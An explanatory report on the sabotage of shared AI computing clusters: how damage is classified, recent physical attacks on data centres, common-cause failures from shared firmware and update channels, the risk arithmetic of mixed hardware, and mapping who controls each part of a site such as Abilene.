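# Sabotage of Large Shared AI Computing Clusters and the Detection of Destroyed Hardware

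## What a shared cluster is, and what counts as sabotage

An AI computing cluster is a collection of processors, often tens of thousands of them, connected so that they can work on one job. Companies use clusters to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, and to run the finished models for users. A cluster is shared when different parties own it, run it and use it. One firm may own the building and another the machines inside. The operator runs the machines day to day, and the tenants are the customers or teams who use the machines without operating them. Sabotage is interference intended to stop the machines, make them work badly or leave them unusable.

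Much of the writing on data-centre security is about crimes other than destroying hardware. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, focuses mainly on intruders who copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or tamper with them. Such intruders have good reason to leave the hardware running. A saboteur has no such reason, so after an attack somebody has to establish which machines still work.

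### From the chip to the site

The smallest unit that matters is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many small calculations in parallel. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Lee also counts field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, as accelerators. A large operator may run several types and generations of accelerator side by side.

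Accelerators are installed in servers called nodes, usually four or eight to a node. Operators schedule and repair each node as a unit, so one bad accelerator in a node of eight can take seven good ones out of service. Nodes go into racks, also called cabinets. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI capability by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, in which a standard cabinet holds four servers and 32 GPUs and delivers about 128 petaFLOPS, or 128 quadrillion operations a second. A rack of accelerators draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts.

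A site may have several buildings, each containing halls of racks. The same researchers estimate that Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors on 751 megawatts. They put the OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, at about 295 megawatts. At 32 to a rack, 471,000 processors would fill about 14,700 racks, but this is only a rough guide to scale because an "equivalent" measures computing capacity, and the number of physical chips may be quite different. An inspector checking for missing machines therefore needs serial numbers.

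Lee lists five components of any data centre: computing, storage, network, power and cooling. The accelerators are part of the computing component and are useless without the other four. Power comes from the grid through transformers and switchgear, with batteries and generators as backup. Cooling removes heat, and a liquid-cooled rack that loses its coolant has to shut down quickly. Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model.

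The network matters more in an AI cluster than in most computing because, during training, each accelerator does its share of a calculation and must exchange results with the others before starting the next step. The loss of one node can therefore halt a job running on thousands until the operator restarts it from the last checkpoint. Serving a finished model to users is less vulnerable to such failures, since each request needs only a small group of accelerators and the other groups keep working if one fails.

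Management software oversees all of this. Part of it assigns work, installs firmware (the low-level code that runs on a device itself) and collects telemetry, the readings that machines send about their errors, temperature, power and speed. Another part, which the industry calls data center infrastructure management, helps run the facility. Lee describes versions that find a rack with room for more equipment, work out how much power each server needs and draw the electrical layout. A sizable operator could not manage without such tools. They also hold much of the record of what equipment the operator has and what condition it is in, so a person who gains control of them may be able to reach many machines and alter the evidence of what happened to them.

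### Interruption, degradation, destruction

The most useful way to sort the harm is by what recovery requires. An interruption ends with a restart, and the machines work as well as before once the power returns or someone reloads the software. Degraded machines may still run, but technicians have to repair or clean something to restore their full output. Destroyed machines are not worth repairing, so the operator has to find replacements.

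An attack can look violent without showing which of these has happened. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a facility whose servers are intact. A fire in a transformer yard may destroy the transformers but only interrupt the accelerators next door, so a statement about damage has to specify what was damaged. Early reports rarely do this. When Ukrainian drones struck a 63-megawatt Russian campus at Kaluga in October 2026, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* described multiple parts of it as "knocked offline", which could mean either a tripped breaker or a burnt-out hall.

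Whether a damaged node is repaired or replaced also depends on the operator. One with spare parts and a service contract will repair a node that another would scrap. Some operators can simply order replacements, while others may find them nearly impossible to get. The Yandex sites that Ukraine struck that month housed three supercomputers built on Nvidia's A100 accelerators, according to Mint, and Russia has had trouble obtaining advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Losing a thousand accelerators there would do more harm than losing the same number at a company that can order more from Nvidia.

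Data complicate the scheme, because information can be lost permanently even when every machine can be replaced. Iranian drones hit Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, and in September its cloud business said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites. Some sabotage never touches the equipment. The Maryland and Sandia researchers mention the poisoning of training data, which damages the model and which no examination of the hardware would reveal.

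### Stopped, slow and silently wrong

Engineers classify faults by how they show themselves, whatever the cause.

A fail-stop fault makes a component stop working completely. When an accelerator fails this way, it stops responding, the job using it halts, and the operator soon knows. The fault may still be trivial, since some components recover after a restart and never fail again.

A fail-slow fault leaves a component running, but slower than it should. For instance, a chip with poor cooling lowers its speed to avoid overheating. During training, every other accelerator then waits for the slow one at each step, so one slow chip can delay thousands. The chip still responds to the management software, so a check that only tests whether the machine is running will miss the fault.

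Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error. For example, a chip may get a multiplication wrong, and the wrong number then goes into the next calculation. Often this makes no difference, but sometimes it ruins a training run, and the team may look for the mistake in its own code long before anyone suspects a chip.

A saboteur could in principle cause any of the three. So can dust, heat and age.

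### Four ways a record can be false

Owners, lenders and inspectors seldom see the machines, so they rely on records such as purchase lists, repair logs, telemetry and certificates of disposal. Four kinds of false entry in these records matter most.

| In the record | In fact | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Working accelerator | Dead | Tenants who pay for capacity that does not exist; lenders who hold the machine as security |
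| Dead accelerator | Working | The owner, who has lost an asset; the insurer who paid for it; any authority that counts or limits computing capacity |
| Ordinary wear | Deliberate damage | The operator, whose saboteur is still at large; the manufacturer who honours the warranty; other operators of the same equipment |
| Machine present | Absent | The owner and its lenders; export-control officials who approved the machine for that site |

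Some errors in a cluster's hardware records come from fraud and others from mistakes. A failed node stays listed as working whether a technician forgot to log the failure or an operator is deliberately billing for the node. Silent data corruption causes the same error without anyone being at fault, because a faulty accelerator's telemetry can look normal.

When the log lists a dead accelerator as working, someone usually discovers the error by sending it a job. A working accelerator logged as dead can go unnoticed for longer, because nobody sends it jobs or asks about it. It can be removed as scrap and used elsewhere for years. This second error is the more serious one for a government that has demanded the destruction of hardware, or an insurer that has paid for it.

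Deliberate damage can pass as wear because parts in large clusters wear out so often. An operator that replaces failed parts every week usually has no routine for checking whether somebody broke them. If a weakness in one model of equipment made the damage possible, and the damage is mistaken for wear, other operators of that model get no warning.

An auditor can look for missing machines by comparing the purchase list with the installation log, but both documents may be false. Visiting the site is better, though dummy servers may have replaced the real ones.

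### Who has attacked computing sites, or threatened to

States have done the heaviest damage. A Russian attack on 23 September 2026 destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, according to a *Scientific American* article by Stokel-Walker that Interfax-Ukraine carried in Ukrainian as *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* In October, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI development. Mint reports another strike, on a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

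It is unclear how much hardware the Yandex strikes destroyed. 윤 (2026), in *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터*, dates the Vladimir strike to 11 October and reports that thousands of servers were destroyed at once, but this figure is unconfirmed. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*, uses only the phrase "reportedly damaged". Smoke over a roof is consistent with either account, so it cannot show whether servers were destroyed.

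States also threaten data centres. Help Net Security reports that in the spring of 2026 Iran named a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates as a possible target, but no strike followed. Few sites would have been ready for one. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards deal with keeping people out of the building, which is little help against a drone.

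Militant opponents of AI and of data centres have so far worked on a smaller scale, and have mostly attacked supporting infrastructure rather than the computers themselves. Their most damaging act was an arson attack on power cables in south-west Berlin on 3 January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that it cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, most of them until 7 January. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (Frymark, 2026) estimates that it affected roughly 100,000 people and counts 74 care homes among the premises without power. The Volcano Group, which the German government considers a left-wing extremist organisation, claimed the attack in a statement that named the fossil fuel economy and the energy demand of AI as its targets. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but police had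 not identified any individuals, so the only evidence of motive is the group's own statement. The fire destroyed cables, and a data centre on the same supply would have faced only an interruption as long as its generators had fuel.

Two attacks in April 2026 targeted people. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes how a gunman fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Within a week, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police later arrested him as he tried to break into the company's headquarters. The July action by Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, did target a data centre, but it was still being built and had no computers in it. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full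 of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the attack on the Amsterdam building site, and the builder told 24 Канал, in *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*, that the foundation was undamaged and the schedule unchanged. In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to "Burn the Data Centers", according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026).

Threats are far more common than attacks, and harder to assess. *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), by the US security research group The Soufan Center, surveyed online comments about new data centres and found that threats of physical sabotage had "proliferated over the past year". One of the most common themes was that people should destroy the centres before the centres destroyed their livelihoods, and many comments named chief executives and their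 wealth. The survey is decent evidence that people make such threats and of the grievances behind them. However, it gives no count, doesn't list the platforms and doesn't explain how the comments were chosen, so it can't show how fast threats are growing. Comments of every kind about data centres may well have increased over the same year, and threats with them. The survey also doesn't show how many of the people who write threats would act on them. In November 2025 The Soufan Center still treated offline violence as something to come. The nearest precedent it gave was a fire that demonstrators set at an ordinary data centre in Kathmandu, which disrupted internet access across Nepal.

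The events of 2026 seem to support the warning, but they do not provide the missing numbers. American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. Abrams objects to this use of such warnings and argues that law enforcement should look only for signs of violent intent and leave the rest to politics. A site's defenders have a practical reason to agree, because a threat list that includes everyone who spoke at a planning meeting is too long to be useful.

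Insiders are the third group, and their cases are less public. Lee, following the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, attributes the risk to a person's authorised access to an organisation or understanding of it. Insiders don't need a drone or a way over the fence, and some also write the repair log. The clearest example from AI is at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for malicious interference with a research team's model training. Online posts had claimed that the incident involved more than 8,000 accelerators and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures a serious exaggeration and described an incident that spoilt work but did not destroy the machines.

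## Working out how far one flaw could reach across mixed hardware

A cluster that mixes accelerators from several companies is harder to destroy than a uniform one only if the different machines fail separately. A flaw in one company's chips should leave the others running, but servers from two companies may run the same management firmware, take updates from the same system and depend on the same cooling loop, and a flaw in any of these could stop both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared weakness or event disables several units that were assumed to fail separately. To judge how much protection its mix of hardware gives, an operator first has to find out what the machines have in common.

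### Mapping what the machines share

A dependency map can start as a table with one row for each node and one column for each layer the node depends on. For each column, the operator groups the nodes with the same entry and adds up each group's computing capacity. The largest group's share of total capacity is the most that one flaw in that layer could reach. An operator might find that no accelerator model makes up more than a third of its fleet, but that one supplier's management firmware runs on four fifths of it.

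| Layer | What different brands may have in common | Where the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The same accelerator inside several makers' servers | Part numbers in purchase records |
| Accelerator firmware and drivers | One release across several chip generations | Version numbers from each node |
| Start-up firmware | Code from one outside supplier | Server maker's advisories |
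| Server-management controller | Firmware from one outside supplier | Supplier and version for each server model |
| Update channel | One distribution server, account or signing key | List of who can publish an update |
| Power | A transformer, switchboard or battery system | Electrical drawings |
| Cooling | A coolant loop, its pumps or their controller | Piping drawings and controller models |

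One server can need several entries in the map. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1*, which covers a server with eight accelerators, lists one firmware package for the motherboard tray, another for the GPU tray, and a combined archive containing both. The packages are separate, but they come from one company and can arrive in one file, so the map should record the supplier and delivery route as well as the version.

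A map of shared dependencies should also include factories. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. TSMC also makes most of Nvidia's processors. A manufacturing defect could therefore appear in both companies' chips, and a stoppage at TSMC would delay replacements for both. However, neither problem would switch off an accelerator that is already running.

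The map shows how far a flaw could reach, but not how much harm it would do. A bad update that reaches every node may only interrupt work, while a coolant leak may destroy the few racks beneath it. Each entry therefore also needs a judgement of whether the likely result is interruption, degradation or destruction. The map would also be useful to an attacker, so few people should have a copy.

### One firmware supplier behind many brands

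The best-documented overlap is in the baseboard management controller, or BMC. This is a small separate computer inside a server that lets administrators monitor the machine, restart it and install software remotely, even when the server is off. Many server makers buy their BMC firmware, called MegaRAC, from American Megatrends (AMI). In a security bulletin, the computer maker Bull named Gigabyte, Nvidia, AMD, Asus, Huawei, Lenovo, Quanta and Dell EMC as users, and described MegaRAC as common to much of the hardware that cloud services run on.

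A critical flaw reported in MegaRAC in 2025 affected hardware from several companies. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers AMI's own firmware and nine products from NetApp, a storage maker. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) covers servers with two generations of management chip. The Hacker News (2025) listed machines from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HPE security advisory (AV25-205)* (2025) urged users of the HPE machine, the Cray XD670, to update its management firmware. A buyer who had chosen one server from each of these companies for variety would have had the same flaw in all of them. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use.

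A list of AMI's customers does not reliably show which machines have the flaw. SecurityWeek, like Bull, included Dell among the companies whose devices contain AMI's management technology, but Network World reported Dell's confirmation that the flaw did not affect its systems, because its servers use Dell's own controller. Network World also found that HPE uses different management firmware in different product lines. Exposure can also vary with a machine's age. When Nvidia fixed an earlier set of flaws in the AMI firmware of its DGX accelerator servers, all of them applied to the DGX-1, some to the DGX-2 and only one to the DGX A100, as SecurityWeek reported. The operator needs the model and the firmware version, because the brand alone can wrongly suggest that a machine is affected or that it is safe.

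Manufacturers do not always say whether a flaw affects their products. The CERT Coordination Center's *BMC software fails to validate IPMI session* (2024) lists the status of 29 vendors for a different flaw in management firmware. Three had affected products (AMI, Fujitsu and Microsoft, whose own version builds on AMI's), and five did not. The other 21, including Nvidia, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Google and Amazon, were still listed as "unknown" in August 2024, at least eight months after the centre first contacted them. An operator should mark such cases as unknown on its own map, because a vendor's silence is not evidence that its products are unaffected.

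Start-up firmware, which prepares a server before the operating system loads, has a similar supply chain. Lenovo's *Multi-Vendor BIOS Security Vulnerabilities (January 2025)* (2025) attributes the flaws it lists to code from AMI and Phoenix, another outside supplier, and gives their scope as "Industry-wide".

The management controller also supplies part of the record that an intruder in the management software could alter. Nvidia's release notes for the DGX H100 list fixes to the telemetry and hardware inventory that the controller provides.

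### One update, 8.5 million machines

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is the clearest case of a shared update channel causing large-scale damage. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges that a routine configuration update it sent to Windows machines on 19 July made them crash. Many kept restarting and crashing. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft counted about 8.5 million crashed devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines.

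A computer was exposed to the fault if it ran both Windows and Falcon, regardless of who made it. Linux and macOS systems did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organisation that ran Falcon on Windows servers from three makers got no protection from that variety, but one that ran half its services on Linux kept that half, provided it did not depend on the Windows half.

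CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected machines that had not yet loaded the file but did not fix those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be online again. The remaining gap is within the normal weekly variation of about 1%.

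This was a mistake, and the computers survived it, so the case is evidence about how far a flaw can reach but provides little evidence about destroying hardware. To limit that reach cheaply, an operator can send each update to a small group of nodes, wait, and continue only if they stay healthy. A bad update then stops only a few machines, even if the whole fleet runs the same software. The precaution fails if an attacker can change the release schedule, so the operator should keep control of the schedule separate from control of the update's contents.

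### The arithmetic of mixed hardware

A simple model shows the benefits and limits of hardware variety. Suppose a fleet consists of m hardware families of equal size, and each family independently has a probability p of suffering a flaw during the year that stops the whole family.

Each family holds 1/m of the capacity and fails with probability p, so it contributes p/m to the expected loss. The contributions of all m families add up to p, so the expected share lost is the same however many families the operator buys.

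The chance of losing everything does change. Every family has to fail, and the probability of that is p multiplied by itself m times, or p^m. The chance of losing something moves in the opposite direction. All the families survive with probability (1 − p)^m, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.1 the results are:

| Hardware families | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing something |
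|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 34% |

Going from one hardware family to three makes losing the whole fleet a hundred times less likely, but makes losing at least part of it nearly three times more likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose the whole fleet than a third of it.

The 10% is only illustrative, because an operator has no good record from which to estimate the chance of an undiscovered flaw. Independence is also an optimistic assumption when the cause is an attacker, who could collect flaws in several hardware families and use them on the same day. The attacker would still have to find more flaws than for a uniform fleet, but p^m is better read as a best case than as a forecast.

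The model changes most when the families have a layer in common. Suppose that all of them use the same management firmware, and that a flaw in it stops the whole fleet with probability q. The operator loses everything if the shared layer fails, or if it holds and every family fails separately. The chance of total loss is then

q + (1 − q)p^m.

This probability can never be lower than q, however many families the fleet has. With p = 10%, q = 2% and three families, it is about 2.1%, compared with 0.1% when nothing is shared. A fourth family would lower it only to 2.01%. Keeping three families but halving q, perhaps by splitting the fleet between two update systems or by releasing updates in stages, would lower it to 1.1%. An operator with these figures should work on the shared layer before it buys another brand of accelerator.

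Partial overlap is less serious. If only two of the three families share the firmware, total loss also requires a flaw in the third, and the chance of total loss is about 0.3%. The map therefore needs to show the share of capacity that depends on each common part, not just which brands overlap.

### How accelerators divide among designers

Real hardware families differ greatly in size. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026. Google accounted for 25.4%, Amazon for 4.6%, AMD for 4.1% and Huawei for 3.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*, which also puts Nvidia's share at 58% or more in every quarter since the start of 2025.

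Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figures are estimates based on revenue, prices and company statements. Most of the 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, so the decimal places in the market shares mean little.

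If a fleet had the same proportions as the market, with p again at 10% for each designer and no shared layer, the average loss would still be 10%. But a flaw in the Nvidia machines would remove more than half of the capacity, and without such a flaw the loss could not reach half. The chance of losing more than half would therefore be 10%, the same as in an all-Nvidia fleet. With three equal families it would be 2.8%, because at least two would have to fail. Adding small quantities of several other chips makes a fleet look varied on an inventory but barely changes the risk of a crippling loss.

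Other published figures for Nvidia are very different, mostly because they count other things.

| What the figure counts | Nvidia's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power shipped, April–June 2026 (Epoch AI) | 62.5% | Hindustan Times |
| Chips in big AI projects (*New York Times* estimate) | about 90% | Hindustan Times |
| Number of accelerators, forecast for 2027 (DIGITIMES) | 33.1% | UDN |
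| Electrical power in announced deals for 2026 or later (JPMorgan) | 28% | Exame |

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, counts every chip equally, whatever its size. It forecasts 15.8 million accelerators for 2026 and 26 million for 2027, more than 8 million of the latter Google's, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. JPMorgan adds up the gigawatts in deals that AI developers have announced, many of them for sites that do not exist yet. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) warns against reading JPMorgan's figure as a market share, and the bank had first put that figure at 39%. Of the four measures, computing power comes closest to showing how far a flaw found today could reach, though counting installed machines would be better than counting shipments.

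The industry also uses a wider mix of chips than most of the companies in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total, with its own TPUs accounting for almost 4 million of those equivalents. Nvidia supplied most of what Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had acquired. OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, whereas Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A serious flaw in Nvidia's drivers would therefore hit OpenAI much harder than Anthropic.

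None of these figures describes the rest of the server. Epoch cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own ready-made H100 servers brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, and concludes that companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled most of the other servers. Management firmware can therefore differ between two racks of identical Nvidia accelerators, and may be the same in a rack of Nvidia chips and a rack of AMD chips.

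### Jobs that need every family, and jobs that can move

How much a job benefits from mixed hardware depends on where it can run. In the fleet of three equal families, with p at 10% and no shared layer, a job that needs all three at once stops if any of them fails, so its risk is 27%, compared with 10% in a uniform fleet. A job that can run on only one family faces the same 10% risk as in a uniform fleet. A job that can move to any of the three stops only if all of them fail, which is a 0.1% risk.

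A company can come to need every chip family it uses without planning to, even though few would deliberately split one calculation across three designers' chips. If it trains its models on one family and serves them to users on another, losing either family stops part of its work.

Moving a job to different hardware requires compatible software, free capacity, and access to the data and checkpoints. Programs use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software and AMD's through ROCm. AMD describes the two sets of tools as "not directly interchangeable", although it provides a translator for some CUDA code. Amazon, which sells Trainium chips, claims that common AI tools such as PyTorch run on them without modification. Anna Wu, an investment strategist who spoke to Bloomberg, considers moving work away from Nvidia slow and costly.

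Moving jobs between chip families may be getting faster. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that JPMorgan quoted one AI developer whose time to get models running on AMD's chips fell from 6–12 months to three days within a year. The developer credited newer AI models, which did the engineering work. This is one unnamed company's experience, and three days would still be a long interruption for a public service. An operator should count a job as movable only after it has run on the other chip family.

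Free capacity is the harder limit to overcome. If one of three equal families fails while all three are busy, the other two have no room for its third of the work. The operator then has to stop less important jobs, in an order it should agree with its tenants beforehand. The software that makes jobs portable is also shared across families. If every family runs the same version of PyTorch and the same scheduler, a flaw in either should be included in q.

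### The monoculture argument

The classic case for variety is *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft in which Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Windows was itself a danger to security. They compared a society whose computers nearly all ran one operating system to a farming monoculture, a field planted with one crop that one disease can destroy. They wrote that critical infrastructure could fail "in a single blow", in a passage that Windley (2003) quotes in *The Cost of Principle*, and that "the goal must be to break the monoculture". They also warned that Microsoft might use security measures to tie customers more tightly to its products.

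The report caused a row. Dash (2006) recalls in *Revisiting the Software Monoculture* that its publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, and that Daniel Geer lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake. Udell (2003), a sympathetic reader, agreed in *Monoculture on the Potomac* that the monoculture was a global risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". Three years later, CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer thought the risk was unchanged and felt vindicated by the direction Microsoft was taking.

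The publisher's motives do not settle whether the argument is right. A better objection is that a single system can be easier to defend, because all the money and skill go into one product and one fix protects everybody. In the model above, p may therefore rise as m rises. If dividing its staff among three families raised an operator's p from 10% to 15%, the average loss would rise to 15% and the chance of some loss to 39%. The chance of total loss would be about 0.3%, still far below the uniform fleet's 10%. The objection is therefore strong for an operator that mainly wants to reduce its average losses, but weak for one that could not survive losing everything.

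Another reply is that variety is often superficial, and the AMI advisories support this. The CrowdStrike failure partly supports each side. Linux and macOS machines escaped, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. But the flaw was in a security product that only a small fraction of Windows machines ran, so its reach depended more on CrowdStrike's customer base than on the dominance of Windows. An organisation that worried only about its operating system would have overlooked the shared software that failed.

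### What variety costs

Every additional hardware family brings more firmware to test and install. Gigabyte's notice lists four minimum firmware versions for the AMI flaw alone, depending on the management chip and the type of machine. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, but customers had to wait for each server maker to adapt it. An operator with servers from five makers would therefore have some vulnerable machines until the last maker delivered its patch. Gigabyte published its notice on 25 April, and some businesses were still waiting for complete patches in late June, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

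Installing the fix takes machines out of service. For the DGX H100, Nvidia's guide lists 34 minutes to update the motherboard tray's components in parallel, or 92 minutes one after another, plus 12 minutes for the GPU tray. At 34 minutes each, updating a thousand servers takes up about 570 server-hours, which may tempt an operator to postpone it. With several hardware families, staff also have to plan several rounds of updates, each with its own procedure and possible failures.

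An engineer who knows Nvidia's drivers well may be of little help with a TPU, so a mixed fleet needs either more people or people with shallower knowledge of each system. A small operator may have only one person who understands a given hardware family. Every machine in that family then depends on that person, who is harder to replace than a part.

Operators of mixed fleets also have less evidence about each kind of machine. An operator with 12,000 accelerators of one type can learn normal behaviour from all of them, but one with three types in equal numbers has only 4,000 of each to learn from, so an unusual pattern of failures is harder to recognise.

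## Establishing who controls, repairs and watches each part

Two sites with identical machines can face different risks because different companies run them. To find out who could damage a cluster and who would notice, an operator or inspector needs a table of roles alongside the dependency map. The table records what each company's staff can touch, change remotely and see.

### Drawing up the table of roles

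| Role | Can touch | Can change remotely | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips before sale, and those that come back faulty | Firmware and drivers, if the operator installs its releases | Faults in returned chips; telemetry that customers agree to send |
| Server maker | Servers before delivery and during warranty repairs | Start-up and management firmware, through updates | Warranty claims from all its customers |
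| Building owner | The building, and the machines if the lease allows entry | Usually nothing | Inspections, and reports from whoever runs the building |
| Power supplier | Lines and equipment up to the site's connection | The site's supply | Total electricity use |
| Operator | Every node | Firmware, settings, power and job schedule | Telemetry, repair log and inventory |
| Tenant | Usually nothing | Its own software and data | Failed or slow jobs, and readings the operator shares |
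| Repair contractor | Nodes it opens and parts it takes away | Whatever its maintenance account allows | Faults and serial numbers on its own work orders |

These entries are typical, but contracts vary. A tenant that rents whole machines may control much more of the software than one that only submits jobs. Whoever draws up the table should start from the contracts and then compare them with the lists of door badges and remote accounts. A contract may bar the building owner from the machine halls, for example, while the caretaker still has a badge that opens them. Where the contracts and lists disagree, the table should follow the lists, because they show who actually has access.

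Some parties that need a row do not help run the machines, such as lenders and, at a site abroad, the host government. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law may allow a government to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. Such a government would act through the operator's own staff, so its access would not appear on any badge list.

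### The companies at Abilene

The Abilene site is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre building programme. In October 2024 the data-centre developer Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the first two buildings, which Crusoe would design, build and operate. Crusoe described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 "hyperscale" company, meaning one of the largest cloud firms. Data Center Dynamics relayed reports that the tenant was Oracle and the final customer would be OpenAI, with Microsoft as the intermediary between them.

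Once the first buildings were running, Crusoe announced that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators in June 2025. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It puts the computing equipment's power at 824 megawatts and its capacity at about a million H100-equivalents, so the Maryland and Sandia researchers' figure of 295 megawatts probably describes an earlier stage of construction. The site draws power from on-site gas generation and the grid, according to Epoch AI (2026). Baxtel, a trade directory, names AEP Texas as the grid utility.

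| Role | Company | What an inspector would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | What telemetry does Nvidia receive? |
| Server maker | Not named | Who assembled each rack? |
| Building owner | The joint venture, for two of the eight buildings | Who owns the other six, and the land? |
| Building operator | Crusoe, for the same two | Who runs the cooling in the others? |
| Power supplier | AEP Texas and the on-site gas plant | Who runs the gas plant? |
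| Operator | Oracle | Which subcontractors have accounts? |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Can it see the repair log? |
| Repair contractor | Not named | Do Oracle's own staff do all the repairs? |

The site needs an extra row because the company that runs the building does not run the machines. Crusoe's announcement calls Crusoe the data centre's operator, while Baxtel describes Oracle as running the capacity for OpenAI. Both descriptions can be right, but an inspector who asked for "the operator's records" might receive records for the pumps instead of the accelerators.

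Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* invites technical staff to apply for jobs operating the company's data centres or for a paid trainee programme. This suggests that Oracle employees look after the servers, though the company may also use contractors. Trainees belong in the table too, because ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training.

### How far one insider can reach

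Dividing the work among companies limits the damage a single insider can do. A Crusoe technician may be able to stop the cooling in a building but should have no account on Oracle's servers. An Oracle administrator may control those servers but has no access to the machines that OpenAI rents from Microsoft. Separate procedures also limit the damage from honest mistakes, which Lee includes in insider risk along with deliberate harm.

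Having several operators gives less protection against an insider at the tenant. An OpenAI engineer might have accounts with every cloud company that OpenAI uses, and could spoil work on all of them. This would probably interrupt work rather than damage hardware, because a tenant's account seldom gives control of firmware or cooling. Giving each engineer access to fewer projects would reduce this risk, but renting from another operator would not.

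Operators with different names may also depend on the same people or systems. They may share an identity system, which checks who is logging in and what they may do, and an intruder who controls it can create accounts at each of them. A repair contractor's technicians may have badges for several operators' halls. An outside firm that monitors and restarts machines remotely may serve all its customers from one control panel. An attack on any one of these suppliers can therefore cause a common-cause failure across several operators.

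The dependency map can also cover access by adding columns for the identity system, the repair contractor and the remote-management service. Suppose four operators each run a quarter of a tenant's machines, and three of them use the same repair firm. A dishonest employee at one operator can reach at most 25% of the machines, but a dishonest employee at the repair firm might reach 75%.

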